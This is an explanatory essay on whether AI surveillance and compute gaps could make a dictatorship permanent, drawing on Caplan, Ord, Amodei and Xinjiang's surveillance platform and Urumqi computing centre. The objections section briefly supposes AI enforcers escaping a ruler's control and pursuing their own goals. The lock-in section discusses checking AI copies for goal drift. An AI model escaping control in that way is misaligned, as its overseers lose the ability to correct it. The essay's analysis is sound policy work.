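# AI surveillance, lasting dictatorship and the compute gap between states

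## How chips, surveillance and lasting dictatorship are connected

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of a whole population rather than of particular suspects. Governments have long practised it, and for most of that time the main expense was paying people to follow targets, listen to recordings and write up files. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of this work. Some writers on catastrophic risk fear that a government with enough AI could find and crush all opposition, and so stay in power indefinitely. Policy papers add that AI runs on specialised chips, and that companies in the United States and allied countries design and make the best ones. On this view, a dictatorship that cannot get those chips will probably build its surveillance system later or build a worse one, so democracies should keep their lead in chips.

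### What surveillance consists of

Surveillance involves four steps. Collecting means getting data such as camera footage, phone locations, card payments and messages. Identifying means attaching names to the data. Interpreting means working out what the data show, such as who is organising a protest and with whom. Acting means whatever the state does next, from a warning visit to an arrest.

Collecting surveillance data hardly requires AI. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) points out that phones record where their owners go, card companies record what they buy, and messaging services record whom they talk to. Storage is cheap, so companies keep these records, and investigators can search them for past activity. Schneier gives the example of searching for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart.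 That pattern suggests a secret meeting, and an investigator can find it without already suspecting either owner.

Software now does much of the work of identifying people. Face recognition matches faces against a database, and licence-plate readers do the same for cars. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, from licence-plate cameras in the United States to a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam. One of them, Sfera, lets Moscow metro passengers pay their fare by showing their face. By 2022, according to reports the paper cites, police had detained 141 Moscow residents over protests after Sfera identified them.

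Recent AI makes the most difference at the interpreting step. Schneier uses "surveillance" only for the record of where people went and whom they met, and "spying" for listening to what they said. Wiretaps and hidden microphones are old, but a person had to listen to the recordings, so governments could not spy on everybody. Filters that block particular words on social media were a crude substitute and easy to evade. A large language model, an AI model that processes and generates text, can summarise an hour of conversation, sort millions of conversations by topic, and pick out the people who plan to attend a demonstration. It makes mistakes, as human listeners do, but a government can run as many copies as its chips allow. This is Schneier's forecast, and the examples he cites are commercial products that summarise meetings and sort customers' conversations, not police systems.

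People still do most of the enforcement, such as making arrests and guarding prisons. Software influences whom they arrest, but it isn't always sophisticated. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has put many members of the Uyghur minority in camps, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Its cameras rely on advanced image recognition, but Sania and colleagues report that simple rules, rather than predictions by a trained model, determined who was detained.

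Surveillance works partly without arrests, because people who believe the state is watching them tend to keep quiet. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, Olvera (2024) interviewed the economist Martin Beraja, who said AI monitoring can deter people like a police patrol, without the cost of paying and managing the patrol. Steven Feldstein, a political scientist who has interviewed security officials in many countries, told her that agencies often present their systems as more powerful than they are. Part of the deterrence may therefore come from the technology's reputation.

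### Compute, and how to count it

Compute is processing power, which in practice means the advanced chips on which developers train and run AI models. Many of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at the same time. *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, distinguishes training from inference. In training, developers expose a model to enormous amounts of data until it picks up the patterns. Inference is running the finished model on new material. A police force that wants a daily summary of phone calls needs inference every day, but someone else can train the model beforehand, even in another country.

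Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able"). Models that handle pictures break them into tokens too. AI firms usually charge by the token, so multiplying the price per token by the estimated number of tokens in the recordings gives a rough price for monitoring.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the files, so that anyone with enough chips can run it. A state that downloads one does not have to train its own and needs compute only for inference. Not every job needs a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given date. USCC notes that in late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was a small one from the Chinese company ByteDance that describes videos in words. This is close to what a police force would want done with its camera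 footage.

Chips differ in power, so a simple count of them misleads. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, a database from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, converts them into H100-equivalents, after a widely used chip that the US company Nvidia released in 2022:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

H100-equivalents count 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic that suits AI. Google's TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many of these as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. But AI work also depends on how fast a chip moves data, which this measure leaves out, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents (models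 that carry out tasks of many steps) grew 4.6-fold. A gap in H100-equivalents is therefore an imperfect guide to a gap in capacity for inference, which is what day-to-day surveillance uses.

The compute gap between two states is the ratio between the AI processing power available to each. It can refer to chips in place or to chips added in a year, and the two ratios can differ widely. Suppose state A has 7 million H100-equivalents and state B has 1 million, a gap of 7 to 1 in chips in place. Over the next year A adds 10 million and B adds 400,000, a gap of 25 to 1 in chips added. A now has 17 million and B has 1.4 million, so the gap in chips in place has widened to about 12 to 1. But B's compute has grown by 40%, so B can monitor more people than before even though it has fallen further behind A. Much of the argument about chips depends on whether a writer distinguishes a state's position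 relative to its rivals from its ability to watch its own citizens.

Real figures show the same spread. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's accumulated compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the US company that makes the Claude models, cites an analysis in which Nvidia produces 25 times as much compute as the Chinese firm Huawei in 2026. That analysis compares a single year's output from two companies rather than two countries, and it leaves out the compute China imports.

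The AI chip market is growing so fast that new chips soon provide most of the installed compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the latest year's chips would make up about 60% of all the compute ever sold. Export controls, the US and allied rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, therefore have more effect than one might expect, given that they leave existing chips where they are.

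Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) distinguishes between how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it. A company can rent chips in another country, so a count by location can credit them to the wrong state.

### The argument in five claims

Written out in full, the argument runs from chips to catastrophe like this:

1. More compute gives a state better AI models and more inference.
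2. More inference gives it wider monitoring.
3. Wider monitoring gives it more effective repression.
4. More effective repression gives a longer-lived regime.
5. A regime that nothing can remove is a catastrophe on the scale of other global risks.

Most of the case that more compute leads to better models comes from a paper by Anthropic, which competes with the companies it describes. The paper argues that models have become more capable with more compute for over a decade, and that better algorithms do not substitute for chips because researchers need compute to discover them. It also says that Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones, partly by getting round the chip controls and partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation produces a better model with less compute, so the more it explains the Chinese developers' progress,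 the weaker the link between chips and models.

More inference capacity lets a state expand monitoring only where that capacity is in short supply. Feldstein told Olvera that security agencies often fail to share data with each other. Extra chips do not solve that problem. A state also needs cameras and legal or practical access to messages.

Anthropic links monitoring to repression by arguing that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI may end that dependence. The argument also depends on how effective the repression would be. Sania and colleagues report that the Xinjiang system flagged people on grounds as arbitrary as changes in their facial expressions. Mass detention on such grounds can terrorise a population, but it's a poor way to find the few people who are plotting something.

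Effective repression doesn't always keep a regime in power. Olvera notes that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept dissent from taking root for decades with human informers and no AI. The state it protected still collapsed, so an argument for permanence has to explain how AI would have changed that outcome. The argument also jumps from a regime that lasts longer, in the fourth claim, to one that lasts for good, in the fifth. Lasting for good requires entrenchment, which some writers call "lock-in", meaning that a regime has become so secure that none of the usual causes of a regime's fall can be expected to remove it.

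The final claim depends on how "existential risk" is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and Toby Ord's 2020 definition is also based on the loss of humanity's long-term potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) concludes that a repressive autocracy that became stable would, like extinction, destroy that potential. The paper classifies AI surveillance as a risk factor, meaning something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself, but gives no numerical estimate of the likelihood. It also mostly discusses a global regime. A permanent dictatorship in one country would be terrible for the people in it but would not obviously destroy everyone else's potential, so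 the claim needs some account of how the regime comes to dominate the world.

The five claims are each plausible, but they are less likely to all be true. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all five together about 33%. Even if an early claim is false, the danger described at the end of the argument may remain. For example, if large-scale repression turns out to need few chips, the case for export controls weakens, but the concern about permanent dictatorship stays as strong or grows, since more governments could afford the system.

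### Three separate questions

It therefore helps to separate three questions that writers on the subject often treat as one: whether AI helps a state repress its people, whether it makes the regime permanent, and whether denying the state chips would prevent either.

AI might make a police force much better at breaking up protests without keeping the ruler in power, since he could still lose a war or be overthrown by his own generals. AI might also do everything that the pessimists fear on hardware that export controls don't reach. Sania and colleagues conclude that authoritarian uses of AI do not depend on highly capable models. Their six cases, chosen partly because enough public information existed in English, can show that modest systems suffice for serious abuse, but not how much worse the abuse would be with better systems, which is the part a chip embargo might affect.

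Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would delay China's access to the AI abilities of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, but not prevent it. A two-year delay may matter a great deal to a dissident, but against a regime that would otherwise last for ever, it helps only if somebody uses the time. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, whom Olvera quotes, suggests using it to speed up the development of technology that protects people from surveillance, such as better encryption and tools for anonymous communication.

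China is the usual example because it is the world's largest authoritarian state and has the only well-funded AI developers outside the United States that Anthropic judges to be chasing the frontier. But according to the 2019 index that Olvera cites, 56 of 176 countries were using AI in some form for public security, and Sania and colleagues found features that enable abuse in both democracies and autocracies. If more compute does mean wider monitoring, the United States is the state best placed to carry it out.

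## The argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent

The idea that technology could make a dictatorship permanent is older than today's AI systems. The economist Bryan Caplan developed it in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), after posting the highlights on Econlib in 2005. AI plays almost no part in his version. Later writers kept much of his reasoning but replaced brain scans and genetic engineering with AI.

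### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Caplan writes about totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life, rather than dictatorships in general. He takes the dangers he lists for these regimes from George Orwell's novel *1984*. In the novel, a ruling group can fall because foreigners conquer it, because it governs so badly that the masses revolt, because a strong and discontented middle group forms below it, or because it loses the will to rule. A ruling group that guarded against all four would, according to the novel, stay in power permanently.

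Real totalitarian regimes did not last long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only a crushing military defeat removed his regime. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and it was later leaders who changed their countries. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, released most of the slave labourers and let the party treat Stalin as a tyrant, which demoralised the faithful. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985, and his moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping moved towards free markets soon after Mao's death in 1976.

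Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He therefore rejects the explanation that these systems simply didn't work. He thinks the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. They had lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and party elites were the most likely to see those countries for themselves.

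A totalitarian regime therefore faces a dilemma. If it stays open to the world, foreign influence makes its potential future leaders less reliable. If it shuts itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, it stops learning from other countries and eventually falls so far behind that they can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no other countries to influence its future leaders or remove it. A world divided among a few totalitarian states would come close to escaping it.

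The evidence for this is thin. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point. His dilemma also applies less well to today's China, because he classes China after Mao as authoritarian rather than totalitarian. He notes that authoritarian regimes have been durable, since many give their citizens enough prosperity that contact with foreigners does little damage. If he is right, the Chinese Communist Party could last a long time with or without AI.

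Caplan is more sceptical about the effect of surveillance than most people who cite him. He thinks better monitoring would make it easier to root out dissent but probably wouldn't make a totalitarian regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet state kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to the regime came from closet sceptics inside the party, whom ordinary surveillance does little to expose. He worries more about technologies that would solve the problem of succession: brain scans that identify sceptics, drugs that make people docile, genetic tests that keep independent minds out of the party, and life extension that keeps the leader alive.

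Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for 1,000 years or more. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, he would lower his estimate to 3% with parents free to decide how to use the screening, or raise it to 10% with extensive government regulation. He would lower his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if only one country remained.

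Caplan admits these are guesses, but the differences between them are informative. Control over a dangerous technology changes his estimate about threefold, while the number of countries changes it 250-fold. His figures imply that he gives world government at most a one-in-five chance, because anything higher, multiplied by the 25% risk he assigns if there is one, would exceed his total of 5%. So the best-known probability in this debate depends mostly on world politics. It is not an estimate of how likely one country's dictatorship is to become permanent, and Caplan did not have modern AI in mind when he made it.

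### Lasting regimes and lasting values

Toby Ord discusses lasting dystopias in the fifth chapter of *The Precipice* (2020). The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours cites it alongside Caplan in its problem profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Ord sorts dystopias by who wants them. A small group may impose one on everybody else, people may be stuck in one that nobody wants because they cannot coordinate to leave it, or they may sincerely want a world far worse than they could have had. Only the imposed kind needs secret police. The argument depends on the claim of permanence, because Ord defines existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's long-term potential. A global tyranny that collapsed after a terrible century, and from which people recovered, would not count as one.

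William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) focuses on values more than governments. He uses "value lock-in" to mean an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. According to *What is lock-in*, a survey of the concept, his argument draws on ancient China's Hundred Schools of Thought, the invention of writing, and the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. In China, rival schools of philosophy competed until rulers suppressed some and backed others, and Confucianism was then the official doctrine for most of two thousand years. AGI could preserve values more faithfully than any school of philosophy, because software can be copied exactly and has no natural lifespan.

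The Chinese example is better evidence that a philosophy can last than that a regime can, because Confucianism survived while dynasty after dynasty fell. A permanent dictatorship needs both lasting goals and an institution that keeps the power to pursue them.

### How software could outlast a ruler

For some years, writers who relied on lock-in had little support for the claim that it was technically possible. Holden Karnofsky, who based a series of essays partly on the idea, admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman wrote a longer treatment, "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In", which Forethought, a research organisation, lists under October 2022 on its author page *Carl Shulman*.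 They argue that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue nearly any fixed goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

The argument starts with recording what the ruler wants. Written doctrine does this badly because somebody has to interpret it. Deng, for example, brought in markets under the name of "socialism with Chinese characteristics". An AI system that had learned the ruler's judgement in detail could apply it to situations he never faced, even after his death. A more speculative method is whole-brain emulation, simulating a person's brain closely enough that the simulation thinks as that person would.

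The next step is to keep that record intact. Computers already do this by storing extra copies of data and correcting any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between two checks. With three copies, an error survives only if two copies fail at the same place, and the probability of that is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. With five copies, three must fail at the same place, and the probability falls to about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³, or one in 10¹⁷. In a file of ten trillion bits, three copies would leave about 30 errors at each check, while five would leave one error in roughly 10,000 checks. A few more copies therefore make random damage negligible for as long as someone maintains the machines.

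The regime would then put copies of the system into every important post, including those in the army, the police, the courts and the factories that make spare parts. Human officials retire, and their replacements may be disloyal. A copy has the same goals as the original, so the regime would never have to look for a loyal successor.

Copying does not prevent a working system from changing, because it has to learn about new conditions and what it learns might gradually alter its goals. The regime could guard against this by giving the working system and an untouched stored version the same test questions. If their answers differed too much, the regime could restart the working system from the stored version. AI systems of different designs could also check one another, and backups in many places would protect the systems against fires and earthquakes.

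This argument is strongest on storage and much weaker on checking goals. The arithmetic above holds only if copies fail independently. If the original system has a hidden flaw, every copy has it too, so they will all agree and pass the vote. Comparing copies with a stored original also preserves any mistakes the developers made at the start. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply in effect that the regime could take its time and test many systems before trusting any of them, which is fair if nobody is threatening the regime in the meantime.

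The conclusion about millions of years is that an institution could last that long once most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up and had given it the means to defend itself. How a dictator of one country would reach that position is a separate question, and he would still depend on people for most of the way.

### Amodei's version, and the enforcers who might refuse

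Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, addresses that dependence in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026. Its section on seizing power has become a standard statement of the entrenchment argument. Amodei reasons that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. He argues that AI has no such limits, so an autocracy that relied on it could be more repressive than any before it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

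He lists four tools that worry him most:

- Fully autonomous weapons, such as millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and also follow every citizen around.
- AI surveillance that breaks into computer systems, reads the world's electronic communications and makes sense of them.
- AI propaganda, in which a personal AI agent gets to know someone over years and shapes all of his opinions.
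- Strategic decision-making, a "virtual Bismarck" that advises the ruler on diplomacy, war and the economy, and on how to use the other tools.

Amodei describes more ambitious surveillance than Caplan had in mind. He thinks a powerful AI might produce a complete list of people who disagree with the government, including those whose disagreement isn't explicit in anything they say or do. If it can, it could serve the purpose Caplan assigned to brain scans, and his reason for dismissing surveillance no longer holds. But software can at best detect doubts people already have. Caplan says Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear, and a rising official may not know himself how he will react to a crisis twenty years later.

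All four tools also depend on what Amodei calls "powerful AI", or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a very large number of AI systems that outperform human experts. A network of cameras with face recognition doesn't meet that definition. If only powerful AI can entrench a regime, the regime needs frontier models and a great deal of compute. Export controls would then be more relevant to whether a dictatorship becomes permanent than to its everyday policing.

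The premise that rulers depend on human enforcers predates large language models. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, considers the objection that leaders need big bureaucracies, whose staff want something in return. It replies that this has been true of every regime so far because every regime has used human beings to terrorise its population, and humans are corruptible, jealous and fickle. A ruler with autonomous weapons might not have to keep any of them satisfied.

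This argument is stronger than the one about enforcers' consciences. By the estimates that Caplan cites, the Soviet state killed about 20 million civilians and Maoist China about 65 million. Both found enough people to do the killing, so conscience evidently did little to limit them. But every dictator has had trouble paying and trusting enforcers, and a dictator would not have to reward a machine with a government post.

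Refusal may still matter at particular moments, such as when a general receives an order to fire on a crowd or cancel an election. Amodei makes this narrower claim about governments in general in a later 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. This claim is easier to defend because it requires only that some soldiers sometimes refuse.

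In the January essay Amodei also ranks the actors he fears. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines strong AI, autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the safeguards against turning its army on its citizens. Undemocratic countries that host large datacentres come third, because they could seize the machines and run frontier models, though they couldn't develop new ones. AI companies come last, including by implication his own.

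### Which causes of collapse monitoring affects

Dictatorships usually fall through revolt, coup, elite split, succession, economic failure or foreign defeat. Monitoring does not affect these equally.

AI surveillance most directly affects the chance of revolt. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020) describes how repression in general makes disloyalty riskier and makes it harder for groups to mobilise. A government that can read messages can arrest organisers before a crowd forms. Statistical studies of unrest test how well this works in practice.

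The effect of AI surveillance on coups is harder to judge. Officers plotting a coup are few and know how the state watches its enemies, but they still have to talk to one another, and monitoring makes that riskier. However, whoever does the monitoring learns which officers are disloyal and could join them instead of reporting them.

A split among the elite doesn't have to involve a secret. When leaders openly disagree about policy, or agree that the ruler has to go, intercepting their communications helps him only if he still has loyal people to act on the information. Other leading Communists removed Khrushchev from power peacefully. Monitoring could have warned him, but he would have needed somebody willing to arrest them.

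Surveillance does not solve the problem of succession. It may help a ruler screen possible heirs, but after he dies, his heir controls the screening system and can change its criteria. The solutions in the literature on entrenchment are a government of copied AI systems or a ruler who does not age, neither of which is a form of surveillance.

Monitoring also can't grow food or win wars, though it may help a ruler find out what is going wrong. People in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, and Caplan thinks this contributed to blunders such as Stalin's disregard of the evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A ruler who can read private messages might learn what his officials won't tell him, but officials who know he reads them will be careful there too. In any case, Caplan's history suggests that economic failure endangers a regime mainly when it leads the elite to lose faith.

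These distinctions help explain why East Germany collapsed despite the Stasi. Caplan attributes the fall of the Soviet satellite states to reforms that started in Moscow. Better monitoring in East Berlin would not have changed who led the Soviet Union. Amodei's other tools might have saved the regime if they had made East Germany strong enough to do without Soviet protection, but that's a much larger claim about AI.

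Steven Feldstein told the Human Rights Foundation that the biggest lasting threat to modern autocrats is their own people, who may revolt or vote them out, whereas Caplan looks for the threat inside the party. They have different regimes in mind, since many autocrats now hold elections they could lose and Stalin did not. According to a count that Kling quotes in *1984 finally has arrived*, 44 authoritarian regimes fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests unseated ten of them, and another 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests.

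A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much longer monitoring could keep a regime in power. If a regime has the same chance of falling every year, its average lifetime is one divided by that chance, so a regime with a 2% chance lasts 50 years on average. If its risks resemble those in the count, and monitoring prevents every fall through protest but changes nothing else, the average rises by a factor of 44/34, to about 65 years. If monitoring also prevents every electoral defeat, the factor is 44/15, and the average is nearly 150 years.

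That would be dreadful for the people who live there, but it wouldn't make the regime permanent. To have an even chance of surviving 1,000 years, the period in Caplan's estimate, a regime's yearly chance of falling, from all causes together, must be about 0.07%. The regime in the example would still be at 0.7%, ten times too high. The causes are not really independent. Large crowds sometimes persuade generals to abandon a ruler, so stopping protests may also stop some coups, but officers who see no prospect of peaceful change have more reason to plot. In either case, a ruler who wants to last must deal with nearly every cause of collapse. This is why Amodei's argument relies on weapons, propaganda and strategy as well as surveillance, and why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's relies on AI successors.

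### Objections and replies

One objection is that AI enforcers might not obey either. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI system has the goals its developers intended, so a ruler who hands his army to one takes a serious risk. The blogger thezvi complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei, that Amodei's essay plays down the danger from AI systems themselves. If that's right, a dictator who automates his police may lose power to them. Unfortunately, this doesn't help his subjects much, because an AI system that escaped his control could pursue its own goals just as persistently, and the result might be a different kind of entrenchment. A ruler who is already afraid of his generals may also well accept the risk.

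Developers can also train a system to refuse some orders. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons be required to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders. This may protect a democracy whose courts still work, but it offers little protection where the ruler appoints the judges or has engineers who can retrain the system.

Even if AI systems obey orders perfectly, a ruler has good reason to fear whoever holds the passwords, writes the updates and maintains the datacentre, because that person could change whose orders the systems obey. A commenter on Kling's post says that autocrats used to need control over the military and police, and will now have to control certain engineers and coders too. Amodei observes that AI tools need very few operators. This leaves a dictator with fewer people who might refuse an order, but each of them could do alone what once took a conspiracy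 of military officers.

The usual reply is to divide control. The ruler could require several officials to approve any change, keep them apart, and have other AI systems watch them, much as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose having differently designed systems check one another. This seems workable once everything is in place. The danger to the ruler comes earlier, while engineers are still installing a system that will make them and most of the ruling elite dispensable. Both groups can see where the project leads and have good reason to stop it or take it over. Advocates of the entrenchment argument have not really explained how a ruler gets through that period, although many elites in the past have failed to act against a dictator until it was too late.

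Foreign rivals are the hardest problem for the claim that a single country could become a permanent dictatorship. Hitler's regime had firm control at home, but the Allied armies still defeated it. Nuclear weapons may make conquest too dangerous to attempt, but Caplan's point about stagnation still applies over a long enough period. A closed regime falls behind, and its neighbours may eventually find a low-risk way to remove it. AI might prevent this stagnation by doing the research that a frightened population doesn't, which would let the regime stay closed without growing weak.

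Amodei answers that the leading country may be able to overpower everyone else. If one country's military controlled powerful AI and no other country had the equivalent, he thinks the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. Caplan thought a similar suggestion from Bostrom highly implausible, because with modern communications no country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to rearrange world politics. But he was writing before AI depended on enormous stocks of specialised chips, which are much harder to copy than ideas.

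The compute gap therefore affects permanence by changing a dictatorship's strength against rival states, which has little to do with surveillance of citizens. A dictatorship that is behind in compute may still monitor its whole population, but it cannot count on being unbeatable, and on Caplan's reasoning the survival of freer and richer rivals would keep undermining its elite. One that is far ahead might remove those rivals. The same applies to a democracy that gains an overwhelming lead and later loses its safeguards, and no one outside would then be strong enough to help.

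## Xinjiang's surveillance computers and the American chips in them

Xinjiang is the best-documented case of a government using AI chips to repress people. Human rights researchers have reverse-engineered the police's software, reporters have traced American chips to a surveillance centre in the regional capital, and government contracts show what local authorities ordered. Analysts can use these records to estimate how much processing power the repression needed, and therefore whether withholding chips could have limited it.

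### From data to detention

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collects data about Xinjiang's residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app officials use to communicate with the platform and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password, so they couldn't see anyone's records or connect to the central system. The evidence is therefore stronger on what the app requires of officials than on what the central computers do with the information they submit.

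Part of the platform's data comes from street cameras, some with face recognition, and from "wifi sniffers" that record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints log who passes through. The platform also draws on records of parcel deliveries, electricity use and visits to petrol stations, and links the data to each person's national identity number.

People enter much of the rest by hand. The app prompts officials for details as small as the colour of a resident's car and their height to the centimetre. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit homes regularly, and many of these details come from those visits. In a related campaign, the authorities collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65.

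As far as Human Rights Watch could tell, much of the platform runs on simple conditional rules. If the person driving a car is not its registered owner, for example, the platform prompts an officer to investigate. Reading the number plate and recognising the driver may require AI, but any office computer can check whether two names match. Other grounds for suspicion include using more electricity than normal, leaving one's registered area without permission, avoiding the front door, and having a relative with a new phone number. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the central system also uses more advanced analysis.

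An officer who receives a case questions the person, may search their phone, and reports back through the app. The app treats 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting around internet censorship. Officials then go through lists of suspects and decide whom to detain. The authorities send some people to prisons or "political education" camps, and put others under house arrest or bar them from leaving their district or the country. The platform sends real-time warnings to checkpoints so that police can stop people on the lists.

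*The Karakax List*, an analysis of a leaked document from one Xinjiang county, covers 311 people whom the state had interned at some point. All of them were related to somebody who had gone abroad and not returned. The document may simply be a file on such families, so it doesn't prove that having relatives abroad was the reason for each internment. But officials could compile a file like that from family registers and border records, without AI.

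The system also makes it easy to look people up. In a May 2019 New York Times article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Chris Buckley and Paul Mozur describe a technician demonstrating a police system for the city of Kashgar. She could pull up live video from any surveillance camera, or the photo and home address of a person passing through a checkpoint.

The authorities seem to have been shorter of officials' time than of processing power. Human Rights Watch quotes one official lamenting that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that their eyes were red. The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and falling short is risky because the same campaign detains officials it considers disloyal. Faster chips would have produced more names for officials to investigate, and would have saved labour only if software could also do the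 investigating.

### The computing centre in Urumqi

Video analysis in Xinjiang used powerful chips. *How China's Intrusive Surveillance Runs On US AI Technology* (Mozur and Clark, 2020), a New York Times investigation, traced the hardware in the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, which opened in 2016. The Chinese company Sugon built the centre with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Security forces run two data centres next door, and six prisons and re-education centres are nearby.

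Local officials said in 2017 that the centre could search 100 million photos in a second and would support Sharp Eyes, a police surveillance project. By 2018, according to company disclosures, it could connect to 10,000 video feeds and analyse 1,000 of them at once. These figures come from people who had an interest in impressing the Communist Party or selling computers. When a New York Times reporter tried to visit in 2019, plainclothes police followed him and a guard turned him away.

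If the figures are right, the centre could process 24,000 hours of footage a day, nearly three years' worth. But it could analyse only a tenth of the feeds it could connect to, which suggests that chips limited it. This is the best evidence from Xinjiang that more compute would have meant wider monitoring. Jack Poulson, a former Google engineer, told Mozur and Clark that a state with that many cameras struggles mainly to find the events that interest it, and that it needs AI to do so on a large scale.

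By current standards the machine was small. TOP500's *Xinjiang SC Center*, a page from the ranking of the world's fastest computers, doesn't say how many GPUs it had, but the number of processor cores allows a good guess. The 2019 version had 44,720 cores. That exactly matches 130 servers, each with two 12-core Intel processors and four Nvidia V100 chips, if each V100 counts as 80 cores:

130 × (2 × 12 + 4 × 80) = 44,720

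So the machine probably had 520 V100s. The same method gives 480 of the older P100 chips for the 2018 version. Going by Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can do eight or nine times as many 16-bit operations per second as a V100, which makes the whole 2019 machine equal to about 60 H100s. Eight modern servers would hold them. (In Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, the figure would be lower still.)

Sugon told the New York Times that the centre was originally for tracking licence plates and other city management, but that its systems proved ineffective and now served other purposes. If that is true, the most famous surveillance computer in Xinjiang didn't work very well. But Sugon had an obvious motive to play down the surveillance, and in September 2020 Chinese official media were still describing the complex as a centre for processing video and images.

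Intel and Nvidia said they had been unaware of what they called misuse of their technology, and Mozur and Clark found no evidence that the sales broke any law. But Nvidia had praised the video surveillance in Urumqi in marketing materials from about 2015. The company replied that surveillance was then a normal part of discussions about "smart cities". Intel said it would cut back or end sales to any customer it found using its chips for human rights abuses. It had stopped selling supercomputer chips to Sugon but still sold the company lower-end ones.

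Later investigations suggest there were other such sales. IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* reports at least eight Chinese police projects whose procurement documents required Intel and Nvidia chips for software that picks out Uyghurs. Intel condemned the use and said it hadn't known about it. An Associated Press investigation, carried by Fortune (2025), concluded that American companies had to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state over 25 years. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's account of that investigation, Intel and Nvidia knowingly sold technology or services to Chinese police or surveillance companies. The companies' denials could still be true, because a seller can know its customer makes surveillance equipment without knowing what the police do with it.

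The investigation also covers servers, storage, and "predictive policing" software, which searches data for signs of future crimes or protests. Controls on the most advanced chips would not have affected most of that trade.

### Restrictions on buyers and restrictions on chips

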